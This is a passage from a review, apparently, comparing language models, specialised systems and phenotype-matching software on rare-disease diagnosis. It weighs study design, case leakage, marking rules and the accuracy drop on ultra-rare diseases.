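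The physician results came from one person. The researchers recruited three senior kidney specialists, each with more than 15 years of experience, but two withdrew because the cases were so complex. The one who finished had to diagnose motor neurone disease, autoimmune encephalitis and phenylketonuria as well as kidney diseases, and could not always think of five possibilities. The researchers acknowledge this limit. Their result fairly illustrates what happens when a patient with a rare disease sees the wrong specialist, which is common, but it is nearly useless for comparing models with doctors who know these diseases. The models' own scores are more informative, because the models used only the kind of information that a general hospital would have early on.

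*RareLens* (July 2026) compared the RareLens system with 23 physicians from ten hospitals, all of whom had completed standard residency training. The test was closer to general practice, as it mixed 371 rare cases with 916 others and the doctors first had to notice that a disease might be rare. Unaided, they flagged 36.9% of the rare cases, while the system flagged 78.4%. The next step was to diagnose the disease from first-visit information. The unaided doctors got both steps right for 7.0% of the rare cases, and the system did so for 52.3%. Doctors who saw the system's suggestions reached 32.4%, well below the system alone.

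These doctors were not rare-disease specialists either, but they may be the more relevant comparison, since most patients start with a doctor like this. The practical difficulty is false alarms. In a larger test without doctors, RareLens caught 77.8% of rare cases and correctly cleared 93.5% of the rest, and 81.8% of its alerts were correct. But more than a quarter of its cases were rare. In a clinic where 5% of cases were rare, the same error rates would mean that only about 39% of alerts were correct.

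Microsoft also compared its AI system with generalists. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that the new system, which simulates a panel of clinical experts, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The comparison used complex cases, not specifically rare diseases.

### Reading the whole record

DeepRare's headline results come from phenotype terms. Several other teams gave models the text of the case or the full hospital record, and their scores are higher. RareLens, for instance, has eleven language models read each case separately and list five diagnoses each. The models disagree a lot, producing about 27 different candidates per patient at the first visit. A ranking program, trained on solved cases, then learns whose suggestions to trust and puts them in order. These are the results on 8,567 cases:

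| Information available | RareLens, right diagnosis first | GPT-5, right diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| First visit: history and examination | 65.5% | 57.1% |
| After follow-up tests | 88.4% | 81.0% |

The 88.4% accuracy is among the highest in the field, but the follow-up information behind it could include biopsy and genetic results, which can nearly establish the diagnosis. The first-visit figure is still high and is better evidence of diagnostic skill. In cases where at least ten of the eleven models ranked a wrong disease first, RareLens ranked the right one first 15.3% of the time. But the cases came from published reports and American hospital records, and authors who write up a case already know which details turned out to matter.

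A second group trained a single model, RareSeek-R1, on about 149,000 texts about rare diseases, a third of them real health records. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested it on 4,306 records from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and it put the right disease first in 68.4% of them. A model can do well on such a test by learning the habits of particular hospitals, so its score of 71.9% on 283 records from elsewhere is more important. GPT-5 scored 57.8% on those 283 records without special training. RareSeek-R1 was much weaker in some fields, scoring only 28.6% on rare immune diseases at the original hospitals. The paper also reports that RareSeek-R1 performed on par with experienced physicians.

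Exomiser put the right disease first in 4.6% of the outside records. The researchers had used software to extract the phenotype terms, so the result supports the defenders' point that Exomiser depends on expert coding. Records can also hold clues that no phenotype term captures, such as how a patient responded to treatment. But some of the records mentioned genetic findings, which again made the task easier than early diagnosis.

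RaDaR is a smaller open model that a hospital can run itself. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, trained it on 49,170 published cases and about twice as many synthetic ones. They then tested it on patient records from four hospitals, and ran DeepRare at three of them for comparison. Their main measure was top-5 accuracy, so the figures look higher than they would for the first diagnosis alone:

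| Hospital | RaDaR, right diagnosis in top 5 | DeepRare, right diagnosis in top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Peking Union Medical College Hospital, Beijing | 66.9% | 32.2% |
| Xuanwu Hospital, Beijing | 72.6% | 37.1% |
| Xijing Hospital, Xi'an | 84.1% | 63.0% |
| KK Women's and Children's Hospital, Singapore | 48.1% | Not compared |

RaDaR did better than every other open model in the study. At Peking Union, it scored five percentage points higher than DeepSeek-R1, which is about twenty times its size. RaDaR's lower score in Singapore suggests that performance at one hospital does not reliably predict performance at another.

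The DeepRare column gives reason to doubt that the accuracy reported in the *Nature* study will hold at other hospitals. In the contest with physicians at Xinhua Hospital, DeepRare had the right disease in its top five for 78.5% of cases, but here the figure was about a third at two hospitals. Chen, Zhou and colleagues put this down partly to errors and omissions when DeepRare converts notes into phenotype terms, and RaDaR also did much worse when it received only such terms. Their comparison calls for some caution because DeepRare is a rival to their own model. Even so, hospitals can't assume they will reproduce DeepRare's published accuracy without testing it on their own patients.

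### Naming the disease before the doctors did

A model that is no more accurate than a specialist could still be valuable if it reached the right diagnosis sooner. To see whether RaDaR would have done so, Chen, Zhou and colleagues found 113 patients at one of the two Beijing hospitals who had confirmed rare diseases and had made several visits without a diagnosis. For each visit, RaDaR received the patient's record up to that point and listed up to ten diseases. Reviewers compared the first visit at which the list included the right disease with the visit at which a clinician first recorded suspecting it.

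RaDaR identified the disease before the clinicians suspected it in 61% of cases (69 patients) and at the same visit in 26%. It missed the disease in 13%. On average, it was ahead of the clinicians by 1.62 visits, or 1.87 months. It was more than three months ahead for 13 patients, including five for whom it was more than ten months ahead.

This is one of the more persuasive results for the models, because it tests them on real sequences of visits, before the record is complete. But the average lead of 1.87 months is only about 4% of the total delay. These patients had symptoms for an average of 46 months before anyone suspected the right disease, and 40 of those months passed before they reached the two hospitals. A model used by the patients' earlier doctors might have saved far more time, but the study did not test that.

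Part of the lead may also come from how the comparison was made. Clinicians can have a disease in mind before they write it down, whereas RaDaR's suggestions counted immediately. RaDaR could suggest ten diseases at every visit, and patients made four or five visits on average before the suspicion arose. Someone would have had to read those lists and decide which suggestions justified a test.

An older program had already produced a similar result without a language model. Ronicke, Hirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis?*, tested Ada DX, which uses probabilities to match findings to diseases, on 93 past cases. It listed the right disease in its top five before the clinical diagnosis in 53.8% of cases, and ranked it first in 37.6%. This was an easier target than listing the disease before doctors first suspected it, since suspicion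 comes before diagnosis. Such results from past cases do not by themselves show that patients would be diagnosed sooner.

### Exomiser's lead reconsidered

Defenders of this view also question the sceptics' strongest result, in which Exomiser outperformed seven language models on 5,213 cases. Exomiser compares patients with the HPO's disease profiles, which curators build from published papers. The test cases also come from published papers. If the same paper supplied both, Exomiser is partly comparing a patient with a description of that same patient.

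Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis*, measured how much this matters. They used a later release of the same public collection, with more than 10,000 cases, and found that in 74.6% of them the profile of the correct disease drew on the paper that described the patient. In 19.6%, that paper was the profile's only source. They then removed every finding that had no other source and reran Phenomizer, an older tool related to Exomiser. Its first-place accuracy fell from 44.8% to 12.2%. The correction seems fair, because a new patient's case has not yet been published and so cannot have contributed to the profile.

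The researchers did not run this test on Exomiser, which works differently and also draws on animal data. But Exomiser led o1-preview by only 12 percentage points, so a drop just over a third as large as Phenomizer's would erase its lead. Language models may have had a similar advantage, since their training data could include the same papers, and nobody can remove that advantage as cleanly. The correction also doesn't show that the models perform well. When the researchers combined Phenomizer with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, the pair put the right disease first in only 21.8% of cases.

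Chen, Zhou and colleagues later tested RaDaR on the original 5,213 cases. Its top five diagnoses included the right disease in 48.2% of them, which they report as better than any other language model or phenotype-matching tool they tried. This is much higher than o1-preview's score, which was 36.8% even with ten guesses. It is less clear that RaDaR beat Exomiser. In the original study, Exomiser scored 46.3% with three guesses and 58.5% with ten, so its score with five may have been about the same as RaDaR's or higher.

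### The newest models

Published tests on rare diseases lag well behind the release of new models. One of the more recent general models with a large rare-disease result is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and on its own it did badly. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Policies*, compare it with liteOdyssey, a system that gives the same model a detailed written procedure for proposing diseases and telling them apart. Researchers had developed the procedure by studying the model's mistakes on 50 cases, with feedback from clinicians. The test used 1,193 other cases, more than half of them involving diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million:

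| Cases | GPT-5.4 alone, right diagnosis first | With liteOdyssey |
|---|---|---|
| 320 from LIRICAL, a collection of published cases | 33.1% | 54.4% |
| 150 from Phenopacket Store, diseases linked to Orphanet | 40.0% | 64.7% |
| 150 from Phenopacket Store, diseases with no Orphanet link | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| 573 more from Phenopacket Store | 10.1% | 56.5% |
| **All 1,193** | **19.5%** | **57.5%** |

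The 19.5% is almost the same as GPT-4o's 19.9% on Phenopacket Store cases, but the scoring was stricter here, so the similar figures don't necessarily mean that models made no progress in two years. An answer had to match the exact OMIM entry, so a model that named the right syndrome but the wrong genetic form got no credit. The improvement with liteOdyssey is easier to interpret because the model and the scoring stayed the same. It was largest for diseases with no Orphanet link, which tend to be newer and less well documented. The improvement fits DeepRare's results, where a good procedure also doubled the accuracy of a model that did poorly alone.

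The strongest models of late 2026 seem to have no published results on rare diseases yet. The nearest substitute is *KlinikeBench* (2026), a general medical test that also checks whether a model asks the necessary questions and uses the required tools. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 both reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 87.4%, against an average of 73.6% for all 31 models. Some of that improvement can reasonably be expected to carry over to rare diseases, but the GPT-5.4 result is a reason not to assume how much.

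The same models did much worse when they had to meet every requirement. Claude Opus 5 did so in 29.4% of cases, mostly because it had not used all the required tools. In a test like this, a model can reach the correct diagnosis without completing the work-up, and with a rare disease the missing step may be the one test that would have confirmed the diagnosis.

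## Why studies of the same models disagree

GPT-4o listed the right diagnosis for 13.3% of the long-undiagnosed patients at Vanderbilt. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses*, the same model listed it for 90.1% of 121 cases based on China's first catalogue of rare diseases. Both studies accepted the right answer anywhere on the list, so most of the gap probably comes from differences between the cases. The Chinese cases came from public web text, with no information about specific patients.

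Sceptics and defenders often cite tests of the same models, and much of their disagreement comes from how researchers set up those tests. Scores depend heavily on the information researchers give the model and the patients they choose. The choice of rival tool, the marking method and any earlier exposure to the cases can also determine which tool scores higher.

### Full records and phenotype terms

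Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested RaDaR twice on the same hospital patients, once with each patient's admission record and once with phenotype terms alone. They also ran DeepRare, which works mainly from phenotype terms. These are the shares of patients whose disease was in the top five:

| Hospital | Patients | RaDaR, full record | RaDaR, phenotype terms only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 211 | 66.92% | 35.07% | 32.2% |
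| Xuanwu | 35 | 72.57% | 28.57% | 37.1% |
| Xijing | 27 | 84.07% | 55.56% | 63.0% |

With the full record, RaDaR led DeepRare by 21 to 35 percentage points. With phenotype terms only, it was ahead by about six patients at Peking Union and behind by three at Xuanwu and two at Xijing. Nearly all of its lead therefore seems to come from how it processes the full record rather than from greater knowledge of rare diseases.

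Chen, Zhou and colleagues also tested an incomplete version of DeepRare. They had to leave out PubCaseFinder, one of its component programs, because it was offline in May 2026, and they could use only the part of DeepRare's case bank that the developers had released. The full record may also have made RaDaR's task easier than a first consultation would be. The researchers cut each record just before it first named the diagnosis, but earlier passages could still contain revealing test results.

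The quality of phenotype terms also depends on how they are extracted. Zhao and colleagues asked physicians to judge the terms that different methods had extracted from 366 clinical records. The physicians marked 58.4% of the results as incorrect with DeepSeek-V3 and a simple prompt, and 13.1% with DeepRare's own method. DeepRare's method still lost details, such as the word "recurrent" for a baby with recurrent low blood sugar. When a model diagnoses from phenotype terms, a low score may therefore reflect poor extraction as well as poor diagnosis.

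The language of the prompt matters much less. In the ten-language test by Chimirri and colleagues, GPT-4o ranked the correct diagnosis first most often in Dutch (20.6%) and least often in Japanese (16.9%). These percentages exclude cases in which GPT-4o gave no usable list of diagnoses, which happened 247 times in Japanese and once in English. Counting those cases as failures lowers the Japanese figure to 16.1%. Meditron3-70B included the correct diagnosis in its top 10 least often in English (23.2%) and most often in Dutch (28.0%).

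Those prompts contained phenotype terms that experts had already translated and an instruction to answer in English. A real clinic note in Czech or Turkish, with abbreviations and local conventions, could be harder for a model to interpret. Still, language is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement between Chinese, European and American studies.

### Published cases and hospital patients

DeepRare's first-place accuracy ranged from 78% on 40 literature cases, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as its central model, to 29% on MIMIC-IV, with its default model, DeepSeek-V3. The default version scored 70% on the literature cases, so its accuracy was still 41 points lower on MIMIC-IV.

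Zhao and colleagues describe cases from the literature as relatively easy, since they tend to be typical and well documented. Their results only partly support this. The table gives first-place accuracy on five of their collections, using phenotype terms alone. PubCaseFinder, which is not a language model, compares a patient's phenotype terms with published case reports and disease databases.

| Collection | Cases | GPT-4o alone | PubCaseFinder | DeepRare, default version |
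|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME, research papers | 40 | 2.5% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| LIRICAL, research papers | 370 | 31.1% | 37.8% | 56.0% |
| RAMEDIS, cases uploaded by researchers | 624 | 35.5% | 25.8% | 72.6% |
| Hannover, German outpatients | 88 | 47.7% | 7.3% | 57.0% |
| MIMIC-IV, American hospital patients | 1,875 | 13.8% | 1.1% | 29.2% |

GPT-4o did best on the German outpatients but got only one of the 40 MME cases right. MME covers 17 diseases, so a few that GPT-4o failed to diagnose could account for most of its failures. Whether a case has been published is not enough to predict how hard it will be for a given model.

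Some of the low scores on MIMIC-IV may be due to errors in the answer key. To find patients with rare diseases, the DeepRare study used a language model to classify the diagnosis codes attached to each discharge summary, then used software to match the results to a list of diseases. *MIMIC-RD* discarded most of its patients after medical students checked the diagnoses. If some of DeepRare's target diagnoses were wrong, or had little to do with the hospital stay, even a model that diagnosed those patients correctly would have lost marks.

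The mix of cases also affects the overall average. DeepRare's 57.18% gives seven collections equal weight, so the 40 MME cases count as much as the 1,875 from MIMIC-IV. If every case counted equally, DeepRare would score about 44% and its best rival, DeepSeek-R1, about 29%, reducing DeepRare's lead from 24 points to 15.

### The choice of rival

Exomiser beat GPT-4o on the 5,213 published cases that Reese and colleagues used. But among 424 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, GPT-4o scored 22.4% and Exomiser 13.9%. One study can therefore accurately report that language models did worse than Exomiser, and another that they did better.

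PubCaseFinder's results follow the same pattern, beating GPT-4o's on both sets of research papers and falling far behind on both sets of hospital patients. The program looks for similar published cases, which gives it an advantage when the test patients come from the literature. Unrelated findings in hospital records can also mislead a program that relies on matching. The Hannover and MIMIC-IV results suggest that GPT-4o is less affected by such findings, though its accuracy on MIMIC-IV was poor.

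Differences in prompts can also bias a comparison. When Zhao and colleagues tested language models on their own, they told each one that it was a specialist in rare diseases and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. DeepRare's prompts also required every diagnosis to be a rare disease, so only the models working alone could use up guesses on common conditions. This difference probably explains some of the doubling in accuracy, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

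Chimirri and colleagues gave their models a different hint, telling them that the patient had a genetic disease. A family doctor wouldn't know that in advance. Scores from either study are therefore better estimates of how well a model tells rare diseases apart than of how well it would notice one in an ordinary clinic.

### Marking the answers

Human markers can disagree a great deal. On the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases that Reese and colleagues cite, the two markers gave the same score only 66% of the time. When markers disagree this often, a difference of a few points between two studies means little.

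Clear marking rules help make scores consistent. In *RareArena*, GPT-4o marked the answers, giving two points for the right disease, one for a broader category and none for anything else. Chen, Zhou and colleagues report its agreement with two clinicians using kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.95 with one clinician and 0.97 with the other for the first diagnosis on each list, and 0.83 and 0.87 for the top five. The two clinicians agreed with each other at 0.89, so GPT-4o was about as consistent as a second clinician.

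Software is even more consistent because it gives the same answer the same mark every time, but it can fail to recognise a correct name. In the ten-language study, it failed to match 1.6% to 16.0% of the suggested diseases to a standard entry, depending on the model and the language. The failure rate was highest for Meditron3-70B in Chinese and Japanese, so some of the differences between languages may come from the marking.

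Neither GPT-4o nor software removes the need to decide what counts as right, and the rules differ even within a single paper:

| Test | Marker | Credit for an answer that is close but not exact |
|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues | Software | Full credit for a slightly broader name |
| Chen, Zhou and colleagues, published cases | GPT-4o | Partial credit if the broader category contains fewer than ten diseases |
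| Chen, Zhou and colleagues, hospital records | Language model | None |
| Chen, Zhou and colleagues, patients followed over several visits | Two reviewers | Full credit if the answer strongly implies the disease |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o | No stated rule |

The limit of ten diseases is sensible. It gives some credit for "3-hydroxyacyl-CoA dehydrogenase deficiency" when the patient has the long-chain form, but none for "metabolic disease with cataract", which would hardly help anyone choose a test. Defenders often cite a result from the last of RaDaR's tests, in which it named the disease before clinicians suspected it in 61% of cases. That test used a more lenient rule, and a stricter one might have given a lower figure.

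At Vanderbilt, GPT-4o scored ten points higher when it got credit for naming the right condition with the wrong genetic subtype. That difference is larger than many of the gaps between competing models. Which score is more useful depends on the test the doctor will order. Naming the right condition is probably enough if the doctor plans to sequence the patient's exome anyway, but it may not be if the doctor will test a single gene.

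Which system scores best can also depend on how many of its suggested diagnoses are counted. On the 40 MME cases, the older program PhenoBrain ranked the right disease first only 25% of the time, compared with 70% for DeepRare. But PhenoBrain had it in the top five 80% of the time, slightly more often than DeepRare at 77.5%. Similarly, when Chen, Zhou and colleagues ran their models on *RareBench*, two language models, gpt-oss and RaDaR, had the best top-5 scores, but LIRICAL ranked the right disease first most often. LIRICAL is a program that weighs phenotype terms statistically, and its developers had supplied 370 of the cases.

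### Cases the tools may have seen before

Published cases can leak into a test through a language model's training data, or through the disease profiles that Exomiser and similar programs use. When Jiang, Peng and colleagues corrected for the second kind of leak, the share of cases in which Phenomizer ranked the correct diagnosis first fell by nearly three-quarters.

DeepRare is open to a third kind of leak because it searches a bank of past cases. Zhao and colleagues removed any case identical to a test case, but very similar ones could remain. They also measured how much the search contributed. The table shows first-place accuracy, with GPT-4o as the central model in the first four rows and DeepSeek-V3 in the last:

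| Cases | Model alone | Model with case search | Full DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 2.5% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| RAMEDIS | 35.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% |
| LIRICAL | 31.1% | 41.4% | 51.6% |
| Hannover outpatients | 47.7% | 47.7% | 54.5% |
| Xinhua patients whose diseases are not in the bank | 26.1% | 30.7% | 37.3% |

On MME, GPT-4o gave one correct answer without looking up similar cases and 25 when it did. The researchers say the case bank contained close matches for MME and RAMEDIS but far fewer for the Hannover patients, where the search did not change how often the model ranked the correct diagnosis first.

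Doctors look up similar cases too, and a hospital would want its software to do so. But a close match in the bank may describe a relative of the test patient or someone from the same published series, and most new patients will have no such match. The last row is therefore the most useful guide to how DeepRare would handle a disease new to its bank. In that row, DeepRare still improved on the model alone by 11 points, compared with 16 for all Xinhua patients, so most of the benefit remained. But the full system's accuracy was much lower, at 37.3% compared with 58.3%.

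Finding out what a language model remembers from training is harder. *RareArena* uses reworded case reports, which makes a passage harder for a model to recognise, but the model could still recognise the unusual combination of findings. Testing on records that have never been public, as in RaDaR's tests at four hospitals, is a better check. Memorisation may have inflated scores on published cases, but it can't be the main reason for RaDaR's results at those hospitals.

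Another check would be to compare a model's accuracy on cases published before and after its training cutoff (October 2023 for GPT-4o). If accuracy fell sharply on the later cases, memorization of the earlier ones would be a likely reason, although newer reports may also describe less familiar diseases.

Some test cases include the correct diagnosis in the information given to the model. In one case that Zhao and colleagues describe, the list of findings included "focal segmental glomerulosclerosis", a type of kidney scarring that was also the correct diagnosis. DeepRare treated it as one finding among many and left it out of its top five diagnoses, but a system that repeated the phrase would have been marked correct.

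### Why RaDaR's paper ranks it above Exomiser

Several of these problems affect RaDaR's result on the Reese cases. Chen, Zhou and colleagues rank RaDaR's top-5 accuracy of 48.17% above Exomiser's, but in the original study Exomiser listed the correct diagnosis in its top three for 46.3% of cases and in its top ten for 58.5%.

Exomiser's top-5 score must lie between those two figures. Its fourth through tenth suggestions added 12.2 points in total. If each added the same amount, its top-5 score would be about 50%, and the true score is probably a little higher because earlier suggestions tend to be right more often than later ones. RaDaR would have beaten Exomiser only if Exomiser's fourth and fifth suggestions together added less than 1.9 points, so Exomiser probably did slightly better by the original scoring.

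The RaDaR paper reaches a different ranking because it reran Exomiser, and its marking may explain part of the difference. Exomiser usually names a specific genetic subtype, which it can't reliably choose without DNA data. Reese and colleagues treated clinically similar subtypes as equivalent, so Exomiser got credit even when it named the wrong one. Chen, Zhou and colleagues describe two marking rules for their diagnostic tests, and a wrong subtype would get no credit under either. A language model that gave only the name of the syndrome could still earn partial credit under one of them.

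The two papers may not have used exactly the same cases. The text of the RaDaR paper reports 5,213 cases, but one of its figures reports 5,627. RaDaR had also trained on published case reports, some of which could describe patients in the test. These problems make RaDaR's lead weak evidence that it is better than Exomiser, though they don't prove that it is worse. The comparison also used only phenotype terms, the format that suits RaDaR least.

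### What a fair test would need

A fair test would enrol patients before anyone knew the diagnosis, ideally everyone referred to several hospitals over a set period. Each tool would produce its list of possible diagnoses at the first visit, and the researchers would store it unread until doctors had confirmed the diagnosis. This would rule out published cases and prevent hindsight from shaping the description of the patient. Chen, Zhou and colleagues likewise call for tests on newly collected, non-public cases from several institutions.

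Each tool should get the input it handles best. A language model would read the referral letter and notes, while Exomiser would receive phenotype terms that a trained person had coded, plus DNA data where the hospital had it. The language model should have the same DNA results, or at least Exomiser's ranking of them. Running every tool on the same phenotype terms would also be worthwhile, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the highest-scoring tool was better at diagnosis or just had more information.

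The researchers would need to fix the marking rules in advance and hide from the markers which tool produced each list. They should report both first-place and top-5 accuracy, with and without credit for broader names, and give separate results for each hospital. The test would also need to be much larger than most hospital studies so far. With 27 patients, as at Xijing, a score of 84% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, compared with no more than about five points with 400 patients.

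Such a test would be slow because confirming a rare disease can take years, and some patients would never get a diagnosis. The models would probably be out of date by the time the results arrived. Researchers could reduce this problem by storing the patients' original records as well as the lists, and later running newer models on exactly the information doctors had at the first visit.

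## Why errors stay high on uncommon conditions, and why confidence does not flag them

Better tests would measure models' errors on rare diseases more accurately but would not remove them. Some errors follow from sound reasoning, because a common disease can be more likely even when the findings fit a rare one more closely. Others occur because models had little training data on most rare diseases, or because a patient's record contains few findings that point to a particular disease. Doctors could work around much of this if a model's confidence fell whenever it was likely to be wrong. In the most detailed study, however, small models stayed badly overconfident on ultra-rare diseases while getting more than 95% of their first answers wrong. Larger models did better but still missed the diagnosis for most of these patients.

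### When the common disease is the better bet

Bayes' rule combines how common a disease is with how well it fits the findings. For two competing diseases, it takes this form:

odds after the findings = odds before the findings × likelihood ratio

The odds before the findings depend on how common each disease is. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the findings are under one disease than under the other. Suppose a common disease is 100 times more prevalent than a rare one, and the patient's findings are 50 times likelier under the rare one. The odds of the rare disease are then:

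1/100 × 50 = 1/2

The common disease is still twice as likely. If 300 patients had these findings and one of the two diseases, about 200 would have the common one and 100 the rare one. A doctor who always named the common disease first would be wrong about the 100 patients with the rare one, while a doctor who always named the rare disease first would be wrong about the other 200. Nobody can avoid these errors by reasoning alone, without more information. The same arithmetic explains why a model that screens all patients for rare diseases can raise many false alarms.

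One more piece of information can change the answer. A further finding that is ten times as likely under the rare disease, and independent of the other findings, would make the rare disease five times as likely as the common one. A referral to a clinic where the common disease is only ten times as frequent as the rare one would have the same effect.

Bayes' rule justifies only some misses, however. In the example, the rare disease has a one-in-three chance, so a model should rank it second. Leaving it out of the top ten would be an error.

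Most tests of rare disease diagnosis also misrepresent how common diseases are, because every patient in them has a rare disease. The collection that Jiang and colleagues used has 4,780 cases of ultra-rare diseases and 1,167 of more common rare diseases. A model that weighted each disease by its real-world frequency would score worse on such a test, although it might do better in a family doctor's clinic.

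Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MOBAYES*, were able to change the starting odds directly. In their system, MoBayes, a language model only phrases the questions and interprets the patient's replies. A separate program keeps a probability for each disease, updates it by Bayes' rule after every reply, and chooses the question it expects to be most informative. The researchers ran it on 50 simulated patients with 49 possible diseases. They tried starting odds based on each disease's frequency in the dataset, and then equal odds for every disease:

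| Diseases | Patients | Right diagnosis first, actual frequencies | Right diagnosis first, equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common third | 20 | 70% | 70% |
| Middle third | 17 | 76% | 65% |
| Least common third | 13 | 62% | 77% |
| All | 50 | 70% | 70% |

Giving every disease equal starting odds produced two more correct diagnoses among patients with the least common diseases and two fewer in the middle group. Bayes' rule predicts this trade-off, but the result rests on four patients. "Rare" here also means only the least common third of 49 diseases in a synthetic dataset. The program had to ask at least 12 questions before committing to a diagnosis, and Kesmen and colleagues think this usually gave it enough evidence to outweigh the starting odds.

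The paper also compares MoBayes with GPT-5.4 working alone. MoBayes, using the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano to handle the conversation, ranked the right disease first for 18 of the 20 patients with common diseases and nine of the 13 with the least common. GPT-5.4 did so for 11 of the 20 and seven of the 13. Its first-place accuracy was therefore almost identical in the two groups, at 55% and 54%, although the paper describes a sharp decline in its performance on rare diseases. MoBayes's accuracy fell from 90% to 69% but remained higher than GPT-5.4's.

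Another of their experiments is better evidence that models underuse their knowledge of rare diseases. GPT-5.4 estimated how often each of 18 diseases causes each symptom, and the researchers simulated patients from a separate set of its estimates. Each system's score, out of 100, combined the share of cases it answered with its accuracy on those cases. GPT-5.4 alone scored 95 on common diseases and 75 on rare ones. MoBayes, using GPT-5.4's estimates, scored 83 on common diseases and 84 on rare ones. GPT-5.4 evidently had useful knowledge of the rare diseases that it did not fully apply in conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a smaller drop, from 88 to 79. Each test had only 50 patients. Because every disease had at least one patient, favouring common diseases lowered the models' scores more than it would in practice.

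### How far accuracy falls

Jiang and colleagues looked at the decline among rare diseases themselves. They drew 2,000 patients at random from 10,374 published cases and grouped them by how common Orphanet lists each disease as being. Every language model received the patient's phenotype terms and named five diseases, with a confidence for each. The table shows how often the right one came first:

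| System | Diseases affecting at least 1 in 100,000 | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, best of eight small models on ultra-rare diseases | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, small model | 40.6% | 4.3% |
| Mistral-7B, small model | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B, best of five medical models | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
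| The researchers' own phenotype-matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Exomiser, phenotype terms only | 21.2% | 13.3% |

Seven of the eight small models scored between 33% and 41% on the more common diseases, and none exceeded 4.6% on the ultra-rare ones. The eighth, Yi-1.5-9B, did badly on both. Within the ultra-rare group, Qwen2.5-VL-32B correctly diagnosed 18.2% of patients whose disease affects between one and nine people in a million, but only 0.4% (about three of 703) of those with an even rarer disease.

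DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a far larger model, and its size made much more difference than its reasoning stage. With reasoning switched on, it gave no usable answer for 90 of the 939 ultra-rare cases, and these were among the hardest. On the cases it answered both with and without reasoning, reasoning added 1.9 percentage points, half the gain shown in the table.

The size of the drop depends on how much weight the average gives to well-known diseases. In the full collection, the more common group contained 1,167 cases but only 81 diseases, and 405 of the cases were neurofibromatosis type 1. A model that diagnosed only that disease correctly could score nearly 35% on the group. When Jiang and colleagues gave every disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy on the more common group fell to about 10%. Their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases was then two to six times lower, instead of roughly nine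 to 25 times lower. The small models seem to diagnose a few well-known rare diseases well and most others poorly.

The small models were right on less than 5% of ultra-rare cases under either average. The phenotype-matching program, which gives more weight to findings that few diseases share, scored 23% to 26% using the same terms. The patients' findings therefore contained evidence that the small models did not use.

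Like Phenomizer, the program benefits from profiles that draw on the test patients' own papers, so its accuracy on new patients is uncertain. Its raw score on ultra-rare diseases was 49.4%, which falls to the 25.6% in the table when findings whose only source was the patient's own paper are excluded. Excluding every finding that the paper supports, even if other papers support it too, cuts the score to 5.2%. The researchers consider that correction too severe, partly because the program scored 23.0% on 243 ultra-rare cases from three outside collections. But its scores on those collections ranged from 0% to 53.8%, so a hospital could not count on the average. The program's lead over the small models is fairly convincing under the milder correction, but its lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro is within the margin of error.

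These results do not prove that rarity itself causes the errors, because common diseases also tend to be written about most. Nobody outside the companies can count how often a disease appeared in a model's training text. As a rough substitute, Jiang and colleagues compared diseases with similar numbers of cases in their collection. About 95% of the accuracy gap remained, but matching individual diseases more closely left only 13 pairs. *RareArena* found that accuracy did not decline with prevalence in its own cases, and linked accuracy to how often PubMed mentions a disease. All of its cases came from published reports, so even its rarest diseases had attracted some attention. Jiang and colleagues conclude that neither study separates the effect of rarity from the effect of how much is written about a disease.

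### Little to learn from, and little in the record

A study of hospital patients with rare blood diseases suggests that diagnostic errors depend on both how much has been published about a disease and what the patient's record contains. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 158 unpublished admission records from West China Hospital in Chengdu, covering nine diseases. They removed stated diagnoses but kept descriptions of scans and tissue samples. Each model listed ten possible diagnoses for each patient and repeated the task five times.

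OpenAI's o1-preview did best, listing the right disease in 70.3% of cases, usually in first place. DeepSeek-R1 came second. But every model did poorly on the same four diseases, which were AL amyloidosis, Castleman disease, Erdheim-Chester disease and POEMS syndrome. PubMed listed far fewer publications on these four than on most of the others. Acquired haemophilia was the exception, as it also had few publications but was among the diseases the models diagnosed best.

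The researchers then counted how many diagnostic keywords appeared per 1,000 characters of each record. Records of the four difficult diseases had significantly fewer, but those of acquired haemophilia did not. A disease with a small literature can evidently be easy to recognise if its records contain clear clues. POEMS syndrome, by contrast, can affect the nerves, hormones, organs, blood proteins and skin, so its signs may be scattered through a long record among findings that each have a more common explanation. Yu and colleagues write that both factors significantly influence accuracy, but data on nine diseases from one hospital can show only an association.

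Even a large model can become less accurate when clues are missing. When Jiang and colleagues removed the most informative 30% of each patient's findings, the share of ultra-rare cases that DeepSeek-V4-Pro got right without reasoning fell from 18.6% to 5.6%. The phenotype-matching program's share fell from 25.6% to 16.6%. The test was deliberately harsh, since real notes would rarely omit exactly the most useful findings, but a doctor who has not yet noticed the one unusual sign is in a similar position. Eiz AlDin and colleagues saw much the same pattern in their American hospital records.

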